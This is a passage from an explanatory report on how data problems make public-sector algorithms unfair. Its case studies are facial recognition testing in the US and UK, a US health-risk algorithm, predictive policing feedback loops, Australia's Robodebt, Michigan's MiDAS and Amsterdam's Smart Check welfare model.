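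An agency that knows the tool's error rate for each group and the makeup of the new region's population can predict this change before it buys. The calculation fails if the relation between the facts and the outcome has also changed, as it might if seasonal workers in the new region report their incomes differently. The agency can find this out only by testing the tool on reviewed claims from that region.

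The same problem arises when conditions change over time. Suppose the agency raises the amount a tenant can earn without losing support from $800 a month to $1,000. A tenant who earned $900 without reporting it used to receive too much, but now receives the right amount. A tool trained on old claims will keep flagging such tenants, and adding more old claims would only reinforce the outdated pattern. The agency needs claims from after the change, or old claims with labels recalculated under the new rule. The estimates by Chen and colleagues don't cover either case, because they assume that additional data come from the original population.

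### Facial recognition tests in the United States

Much of the public-sector evidence on how errors vary by group comes from facial recognition, because government laboratories can test different suppliers' software on the same images. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and counts the pair as a match if the score reaches a set threshold. A false positive occurs when the software matches the faces of two different people.

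The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compared face recognition errors across demographic groups in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019). The police mugshots it used were labelled by race, but its other photographs were labelled only by age, sex and country of birth. NIST limited its analysis of these other photographs to 24 countries in seven regions with relatively little long-distance immigration, where country of birth was a reasonable stand-in for race. Country of birth is a less useful stand-in for police in a city whose residents were mostly born in one country but have ancestors from many regions.

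The 2019 results are now mainly of historical interest because suppliers have released many newer algorithms. In slides tracking one developer's algorithms from 2017 to 2026, NIST researcher Grother reports lasting gains in accuracy and lists the use of old algorithms as a risk.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives more recent results, with a table of false positives last updated in March 2025. NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall, then compares the rates for different groups. Each pair consists of high-quality portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The test is demanding because such people are more likely to look alike than two people chosen at random. Better cameras alone will not remove false positives, which NIST says occur mainly because faces are anatomically similar, and occur even in pristine images.

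Suppliers use NIST's results in their marketing. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it ranked first in searches for mugshots among 12 million identities and was in the "top tier" for fairness in false positives. A ranking shows how a product compares with its competitors, but a buyer also needs the error rate for each group at the threshold it plans to use.

### The UK police search algorithm

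UK police search for unknown suspects among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run about 25,000 facial searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. An officer uploads a picture, perhaps from a security camera, and the software returns similar photographs for trained staff to check. The Home Office bought the algorithm from Cognitec.

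The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this algorithm in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December. The laboratory used pictures of 401 actors, extras and police cadets to search a database of about 180,000 photographs, mostly real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

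Without a threshold, the correct person ranked first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold also returns candidates when the person is not in the database, and all of them are wrong. The table shows how often the algorithm found the right person at different thresholds, and how often a search for an absent person returned a false match.

| Threshold | Right person found, everyone | False match, White people | False match, Asian people | False match, Black people | False match, White women | False match, Black women |
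|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the combined figure for Black people is well below the rate for Black women. The rate also differed by age, at 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

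The comparison also depends on whether it uses the ratio of the two rates or the difference between them. At 0.80, Black women's rate was about 100 times White women's, but White women's rate was so low that its margin of error makes this multiple very imprecise. At 0.70, Black women's rate was only about 5 times White women's, but the gap had grown from 10 percentage points to 57.

The strictest threshold in the table, 0.90, eliminated false matches but made misses more unequal. The algorithm missed 13% of Black people, 9% of White people and 2% of Asian people. At 0.85, it missed about 3% of both Black and White people and 1% of Asian people, and the differences in false matches were not statistically significant. On these pictures, at least, the police could have avoided most of the inequality by choosing a different threshold.

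A false match mainly threatens the person in the database, who might become a suspect, rather than the unknown person in the uploaded picture. Most of the wrongly returned people belonged to the same demographic group as the person in the picture, so the mix of people police search for affects who is at risk. The laboratory estimated that if this mix followed recent arrest figures, Black women would make up 9% of the top-ranked false matches at a threshold of 0.70, although they account for only about 1% of the arrests.

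The test may not predict error rates in police work. The laboratory's pictures were generally sharp and well posed, while images from security cameras are often poor. The real database is also about 100 times larger, which gives the algorithm more chances to find a stranger who looks similar. It probably contains a smaller share of Black women than the test database did, which by itself would make false matches less likely for them.

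### How the Home Office and police responded

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, more than a year before the results came out, and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision the following month after forces complained about losing leads. The share of searches that produced potential matches had fallen from 56% to 14%.

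Some of the lost leads were probably false. On the laboratory's pictures, the system still found 92% of the people who were in the database at a threshold of 0.90. But poorer pictures can give correct matches lower scores, so the police may have lost many good leads too. To measure the trade-off, the police would have needed to know how many of the potential matches at each threshold were correct.

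The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. However, according to the Home Office's summary, the police setting finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's results, the algorithm reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups were large. According to the summary, the algorithm is more likely to return some groups wrongly in "limited" circumstances.

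The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had not known about the bias either. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said the office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

The police were also using version 5.5 of the software when the current version was 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec told the publication that later versions were more accurate and had much less bias. An agency that licenses an algorithm therefore needs the right to upgrade, and it needs to repeat its tests when the supplier releases a new version.

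The Home Office chose to replace the algorithm with one from Idemia, selected through an open competition that included tests of bidders' algorithms. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested Idemia's algorithm on the same volunteers' pictures. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test says the algorithm can search accurately at settings with no significant variation between demographic groups. Results in use may still be unequal if the police choose other settings or upload unsuitable pictures.

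The police reissued their guidance on checking matches, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate. In November 2026, the inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. Inspectors also found that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence, and that some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. The same month, the Home Office promised new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

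### Did the training data cause the errors?

The laboratory's test is strong evidence that Cognitec's algorithm made unequal errors, but it does not show the cause, because it covered only the algorithm's results and not the faces used to train it. The pattern could be explained by too few Black women in the training data, a model that captures some differences between faces poorly, or a single threshold for groups whose faces tend to receive different similarity scores.

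The Idemia test makes it less likely that the test pictures alone were responsible, since both algorithms processed the same set. But the algorithms come from different companies and may differ in design and training data, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

Some evidence suggests that better training data can help. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found unequal errors in commercial facial analysis. Rolf and colleagues note that companies then collected more data on the groups with the most errors. This reduced those errors and often improved overall accuracy. However, *Gender Shades* tested software that classifies people by gender, which is a different task from finding one person among millions.

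A supplier could test the explanation by training the same model on two sets of faces that differ only in their mix of groups, then running both versions on the same pictures. Rolf and colleagues did this with skin photographs. A buyer can at least ask how many different people from each group are in the training set, since a thousand pictures of ten people are much less informative than pictures of a thousand people. UK police have had a legal reason to check for bias since 2020, when South Wales Police lost the Bridges case in the Court of Appeal partly because it had not checked enough.

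An agency can reject a product because of its error rates without knowing what caused them. The cause matters if the agency wants the supplier to fix the product, because paying for thousands more face images to train on would be a waste if the problem is the match threshold.

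## How do wrong labels and wrong records turn into wrong decisions?

A dataset can include every group in the right proportions and still record the wrong outcomes. A model trained on it learns to repeat the errors, and a test that uses the same labels scores those errors as correct. Wrong information in a live record can do harm even without a trained model, because a fixed rule can turn it into a debt notice or a finding of fraud.

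### Health spending in place of illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so hospitals and insurers use commercial software to find suitable patients. Nobody records "need for extra care" as a single number, but insurers record every payment, so developers often use the cost of a patient's care in the following year as a proxy label.

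*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these products at a large academic hospital. It compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, all insured, from 2013 to 2015. Unusually for outside researchers, the team had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and data on the patients' later health. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year, and some government agencies also use them.

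The algorithm did not use race, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for its programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. The algorithm still predicted costs well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

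The two findings are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some patients struggle to get to appointments or take time off work, and that discrimination and distrust also reduce the care Black patients receive. In a hypothetical example, two patients each have four chronic conditions. One sees specialists regularly and costs $12,000 a year, while the other cannot get time off work and costs $9,000. If the model predicts both costs correctly, a programme that admits everyone with a predicted cost above $10,000 will admit only the first patient.

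To estimate the size of the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%. This measure of bias compares how ill people with the same score are, so it differs from a comparison of false positive and false negative rates.

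They then trained three new models on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Label | Black patients' share of the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
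| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters if the programme is partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was reasonable for that purpose. A public buyer that wants to help the sickest people needs a different label, and it may not notice the mismatch if the supplier reports only how well the model predicts costs.

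Human review did little to correct the scores. Doctors could decide whether to enrol patients who scored above the 55th percentile, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The result comes from a test on existing records, so it doesn't show how patients fared under a revised product.

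Health labels can also be incomplete, because doctors can record a condition only if they see the patient. A count of diagnoses may therefore understate illness among people who rarely get appointments. Obermeyer and colleagues partly addressed this by checking blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements, which also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

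Proxy labels are especially risky when they record official decisions. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, for example, predicts whether a child will be placed in foster care, which depends on what officials do as well as on how parents treat the child. Fraud labels similarly depend on whom investigators decide to check.

### Labels that exist only where officials looked

Suppose 5% of people in each of two groups commit benefit fraud. An agency investigates 10% of group A and 20% of group B. It chooses people at random within each group, and its investigators always recognise fraud.

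| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People committing fraud | 500 | 500 |
| People investigated | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Frauds found | 50 | 100 |
| Frauds found, as a share of the whole group | 0.5% | 1% |
| Frauds found, as a share of people investigated | 5% | 5% |

If the database labels everyone else "no fraud", it counts 17,000 people as honest although nobody checked them. A model trained on these labels learns that group B is twice as likely to commit fraud, even though both groups commit fraud at the same rate. Removing the group column may not help, because a postcode or type of job can give the model nearly the same information.

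The problem is hard to see when the model is tested on the same records. The database labels 850 people who committed fraud as honest, 450 in group A and 400 in group B. If the model flags one of them, the test counts that as a false positive. The supplier can therefore report good results for a model that has mainly learned where investigators used to look.

Training only on people whom the agency investigated would solve the problem here, since 5% of those investigated in each group had committed fraud. But this works because the agency chose them at random. Suppose instead that the agency investigated people in group A only after strong tip-offs, and found fraud in 150 of 1,000 cases. Group A would then appear three times as fraudulent as group B, even though the real rates were still the same.

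Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) point out in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* that an employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them. Similarly, a parole board finds out whether prisoners reoffend only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

### How decisions feed back into the data

The error can persist or grow once the agency uses the model to decide where to investigate next. Suppose the agency carries out 3,000 investigations a year and divides them in proportion to recorded fraud. It investigates 1,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B and again finds 50 and 100 frauds, which appears to confirm the model's prediction. If it instead sends all 3,000 investigations to group B, which has the higher recorded rate, it finds 150 frauds there, and recorded fraud becomes 1.5% in group B and zero in group A.

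Researchers have studied this loop most closely in predictive policing, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use from a national health survey. Two mainly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them, although estimated drug use was fairly even across the city.

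Lum and Isaac ran a published algorithm from PredPol, one of the largest US suppliers of predictive policing systems, on Oakland's drug crime records for each day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal. Lum and Isaac conclude that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

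A simulation of predictive policing in Oakland studied feedback by assuming that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and adding these crimes to the next day's data. The algorithm's predictions for targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. Because the 20% is an assumption, the simulation shows how a feedback loop could develop but doesn't measure how quickly one developed in Oakland.

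The study has other limits. The Markup (2021) notes that the study did not use predictions PredPol had made for a police force. PredPol replied to critics that its algorithm used no data on race, although location can carry much of the same information. A national survey may miss local differences in drug use, and police may find street dealing more easily than drug use at home. But these effects would have to be very large to explain a 200-fold gap in arrests.

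Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically why the loop runs away. In their simplest model, one officer visits one of two areas each day and records any crime discovered there. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of all the crimes recorded so far. On average:

ratio of new discoveries (B to A) = ratio of visits (B to A) × ratio of true crime rates (B to A)

If police discover crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B, sending 52% of patrols to B would match its share of crime. But whatever the current split of patrols, the ratio of discoveries in B to discoveries in A will be 10% higher than the ratio of patrols, which pushes the next split further towards B. In a simplified version where police reset the split each month to match the previous month's discoveries, B's share of patrols would rise from 50% to 76% after a year and 91% after two. Ensign and colleagues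 proved that, in their model, it eventually reaches 100%.

If the two areas have the same crime rate, patrols settle at a split that depends on chance and on the number of crimes on record at the start. Collecting more data in the same way will not reveal that the rates are the same.

Ensign and colleagues also simulated this model with the Oakland data. Of the patrols split between the two areas with the most recorded incidents, 56.7% should have gone to the first, based on the drug use estimates, but the simulation sent all of them there. Adding crimes that residents reported made the result less extreme, but the split was still wrong.

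### Breaking the loop

The remedy is to give each discovery less weight the more often officials check the group where it was made. In the fraud example, the agency investigated one in ten people in group A and one in five in group B, so each fraud it found counts as ten in group A and five in group B. The estimate is 50 × 10 = 500 frauds in group A and 100 × 5 = 500 in group B, which is correct.

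Ensign and colleagues apply the same idea by discarding records. If police visit area A on 90% of days and area B on 10%, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. This produced the correct split in their mathematical model. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, it moved predictions close to the correct split, although they remained noisy. An agency could use this method with a purchased product because it changes only the input data.

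The correction works only if the agency had some chance of investigating each person. If it never checks group A, it finds no frauds there, and weighting cannot produce a useful estimate from zero discoveries. The agency must also record how likely it was to select each person and whether it acted on the model's score, a tip-off or random choice. If it keeps only the results of its investigations, it cannot calculate the weights later.

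Tip-offs and residents' reports do not depend directly on where the model sends officials, so reducing their weight in the same way would introduce a new error. But they are unreliable if people report some groups more readily than others.

The method also assumes that an investigation is equally likely to uncover fraud or crime wherever it exists. If investigators spend two days on each case in group B and an hour on each case in group A, they will find a larger share of the fraud in B, and weighting by the number of investigations will not correct for that difference. Ensign and colleagues warn that their remedy may fail when discoveries and reports do not track true crime rates.

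Agencies can get more reliable labels by choosing some cases at random and investigating them all to the same standard. However, random checks usually find less fraud than targeted ones, and small samples provide little information. If an agency reserves 300 of its 3,000 investigations for random checks and divides them equally between groups, it will find only seven or eight frauds in each group, too few to compare the groups precisely after one year. Better labels also do not guarantee that a model will make errors equally across groups in use, as Amsterdam found with a model for checking welfare applications.

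### Robodebt and the wrong fortnight

An accurate record can still lead to a wrong decision if an agency uses it to measure something it doesn't show. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to late 2019, used people's annual income to estimate what they had earned in a particular fortnight. The government's Department of Human Services developed the scheme, which mainly applied fixed rules rather than learning from past cases. An agency that buys a more advanced system can make the same mistake with the data it enters.

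Suppose a woman worked 13 of the year's 26 fortnights and earned A$2,000 in each, for a total of A$26,000. She claimed benefits only in the other 13 fortnights and correctly reported no earnings for them. Robodebt would divide the accurate annual total by 26 and assign her earnings of A$1,000 in every fortnight, which is wrong for all 26.

Suppose the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, and the agency deducts 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. She was entitled to A$500 in each fortnight she didn't work. With assumed earnings of A$1,000, she appears entitled to only A$50, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$450 for each of 13 fortnights. The agency demands A$5,850, plus A$585 if it adds a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing.

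Averaging would be accurate for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the errors fell mainly on people with irregular work. An expert who advised the public inquiry into the scheme wrote in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

The department had used the same tax data for years, but only to choose about 20,000 files a year for staff to review. Staff contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt treated the data as evidence of a debt unless the person disproved it. It was designed to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from its first three target years alone. The data may have been good enough for choosing which files to check, but they could not show what someone had earned in a given fortnight.

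Australia set up a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, which reported in July 2023. Its overview, which the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes at length, describes several other faults in the records:

- The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared.
- When it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, it could count the same earnings twice.
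- Employers often gave the whole financial year as the period of employment, even if the person had worked for only part of it.
- The department wrote to former claimants at old addresses or through online accounts they might no longer check.

The scheme's rules made these faults more damaging. If someone did not reply, the system averaged their income, even though only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots. Some people who replied confirmed their annual income because it was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those then in the online scheme.

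People who wanted to challenge a debt might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The debt notices did not explain how the debt had been calculated. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage that Prime Minister Albanese quoted.

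The scheme was illegal because Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Government lawyers had raised this concern in 2014, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's income had been steady. The department therefore needed more evidence before demanding money, even when averaging gave the right figure.

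Better data would have prevented some of the harm. Fortnightly payslips would have shown that the woman in the example owed nothing, and reliable employer matching would have stopped double counting. But other failures came from the department's rules and its disregard for the law. It chose to average incomes, treat silence as grounds for a debt and add penalties without evidence of wrongdoing. It also continued after tribunal members had rejected debts based on averaging.

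Two officials also misled people who were supposed to check the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet submission in 2015, and that the other misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. It cleared the four other people it investigated of corrupt conduct.

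The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. After a court approved a further class action settlement in June 2026, the scheme had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them about data and automation. It said agencies should document the sources and assumptions behind compliance measures and every step of their data-matching programmes. It also said that agencies that automate decisions should give people a clear way to have those decisions reviewed and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

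### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with a system it had bought. The agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Fast Enterprises built MiDAS, SAS Institute supplied fraud detection software, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. Like Robodebt, MiDAS mainly applied rules that people had written.

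A federal appeals court described some of these rules in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period, so a week correctly reported as unpaid could look like a false statement. It also sent questionnaires to people it flagged for possible fraud, and if they didn't reply, the result could be an automatic finding of fraud.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of these cases and found that the system had been wrong in 93% of those it reviewed. This figure is not the false positive rate, and it may not hold for the cases that the state had not reviewed.

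According to Government Technology, the agency has acknowledged that MiDAS falsely accused about 20,000 people between October 2013 and August 2015, when it operated without human review. Some of the cases dated back to 2007, and their records came from an older computer system. CSG warned in May 2014 that the documents needed to resolve converted earnings cases were often no longer available. Staff who wanted to correct a record might therefore have had nothing to check it against.

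Appeals were a slow way to correct mistakes. The backlog of cases waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit covered by FOX 17 (2016).

As with Robodebt, poor records explain only part of the harm. The 93% figure combines errors from old or mismatched data with errors from the rules, so it cannot show how many accusations better data would have prevented. Even a real difference between two income figures does not prove fraud, because the claimant or employer may have made an honest mistake. The legal failure concerned people's right to a fair process before the state took their money. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages for violations of that right, and the state agreed later that year to pay $20 million to settle their class action. A state's contracts largely determine what it can recover from its suppliers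 in such a case.

Findings like these can do further harm if an agency later uses them to train a model. If 93% of 1,000 fraud labels are wrong, the model has 70 real examples of fraud to learn from and 930 people whom the old rules wrongly accused. It would mostly learn to imitate those rules, and it would score well for doing so if tested on the same labels. An agency replacing an old system therefore needs to check how that system produced its labels before giving them to a new supplier.

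## Does correcting the data remove the bias?

An agency that finds a fault in its data can collect more cases, reweight the ones it has, correct the labels, investigate people at random or remove variables. Each repair suits a different fault, and some create new problems. Amsterdam tried several of these repairs on Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, but still abandoned the project after a live pilot.

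### How the main repairs work

Collecting more cases helps when the data has too few cases from a group for the model to learn its pattern. The agency counts the cases it has for each group, finds more in other offices or older files, labels them to the same standard as the rest and retrains the model. Each extra case helps less than the one before. In fraud detection, labelling a new case may also require investigating another household from the group the agency is trying to protect.

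Reweighting leaves the records as they are but makes some count more than others in training. It suits data in which one group has a bad outcome on record more often than it should. The standard method gives each combination of group and label a weight, which is the number of cases expected if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

| Past investigations | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
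|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Western, error found | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, no error | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, error found | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, no error | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group's cases contain an error. This brings the data closer to the truth if investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, but it makes accurate data less accurate if the two groups really did differ. The agency can't tell which is the case from the records alone. Reweighting takes little effort, but it adds no new information about anyone.

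Wrong labels need a different repair. An agency can switch to another recorded outcome, such as illness instead of health spending, or have staff judge old cases again. For this review, the agency writes down what counts as an error, hides names and nationalities from the reviewers, has two of them judge each file and examines the files on which they disagree. The review takes a lot of staff time, and old files may no longer contain the evidence.

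Random investigations, all done to the same standard, give an agency labels for people it would not otherwise have checked. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, 1,000 random investigations will find about 30 frauds and put about 970 honest applicants through an investigation. Investigators may still judge some groups more harshly than others, so the labels can be biased even when the sample is not. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a report that opposes risk profiling by governments, calls it a mistake to treat random samples as the truth when building risk profiles.

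Dropping a variable such as nationality stops a model from using it directly, but the model can still use stand-ins for it. Dropping a variable can also make errors more unequal between groups. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, gives the example of diabetes during pregnancy, which helps to predict heart disease in women. A model without that field would lose accuracy for women only. An agency that drops a protected characteristic from the model also needs to keep that data elsewhere to compare errors by group.

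### What Amsterdam built

Amsterdam's caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to figures from a city official, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, was meant to replace the caseworkers' first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that it also hoped to keep people out of debt, since they have to repay any excess benefit. In one document, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

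The city developed the model itself, so it had more control over the data and design than most public buyers have. It also gave outsiders unusual access. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests on the real data and gave them the totals, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, but the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

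The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. According to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (MIT Technology Review, republished by the Pulitzer Center, 2025), the developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.

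These precautions did not fix the labels. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. The training data were also unrepresentative, because more than 50% of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population.

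### The first test

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. It flagged any application with a risk score above 0.56, and experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The table gives the results by nationality. The last row is calculated from Lighthouse's other figures.

| Result for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---:|---:|
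| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 41% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it judged fairness by the second row, the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. The false positive rate, which is the share wrongly flagged among only those who did not need investigating, was 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants. Both figures describe the same mistakes, so the city's choice of measure made the gap look smaller.

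The gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities was wider, at almost two to one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. When the city checked its caseworkers in the same way, it found that they instead wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often. The model had learned from the city's own investigations but did not simply copy the caseworkers' bias.

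### The reweighting and the live pilot

The developers reweighted the training data by nationality and label, in the same direction as in the example above. On the old applications, this removed most of the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. The city did not try to correct other gaps. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased the difference. The city later said that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

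Internal tests suggested that the Smart Check model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, the city wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

During the pilot in 2023, the model scored 1,582 new applications and flagged 408. Its errors now fell on different groups.

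| Stage | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, old applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse also found that the model flagged too many people overall. It attributes this to the threshold, since a model trained on data in which over half the cases needed investigating tends to overestimate risk among ordinary applicants. Raising the threshold could have reduced flags, but Lighthouse found the reversal between groups harder to explain.

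The weights may have overcorrected. The developers had fitted them to differences between groups in past investigations, and those differences may have been smaller among new applicants. Chance may also have played a part. If the pilot had covered 790 women and 790 men and wrongly flagged 100 of the women and 82 of the men, women would have been 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated both sexes alike.

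According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the pilot's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists at Lighthouse concluded that the model mostly increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody screened the same applications the old way for comparison.

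### Why the city stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city had required an assurance that the model would not discriminate, which its staff could not give. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have preferred to continue testing for about another year. The city estimates that it spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

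More testing could have reduced the uncertainty about the gaps, but no test could have ruled out bias with certainty. A more practical condition would have been to set the largest acceptable gap for each group before the pilot began, and to require the model to do better than caseworkers.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their representatives, had called on the city to end the project much earlier, in March 2022. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing every applicant's personal data in this way was disproportionate. It also objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control. The developers removed age and some other variables, but this addressed only some of the council's objections. Henk Kroon, of the Amsterdam Welfare Association, feared that officials could "hide themselves behind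 digital walls" when someone tried to correct a mistake.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. For example, a model might wrongly flag 10% of both Western and non-Western applicants, but 16% of non-Western women and 4% of non-Western men. Correcting that gap could still leave bias against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, which would be harder to detect because each smaller group has fewer cases. De Zwart also argued that the city had not shown the model was useful enough to justify the risk.

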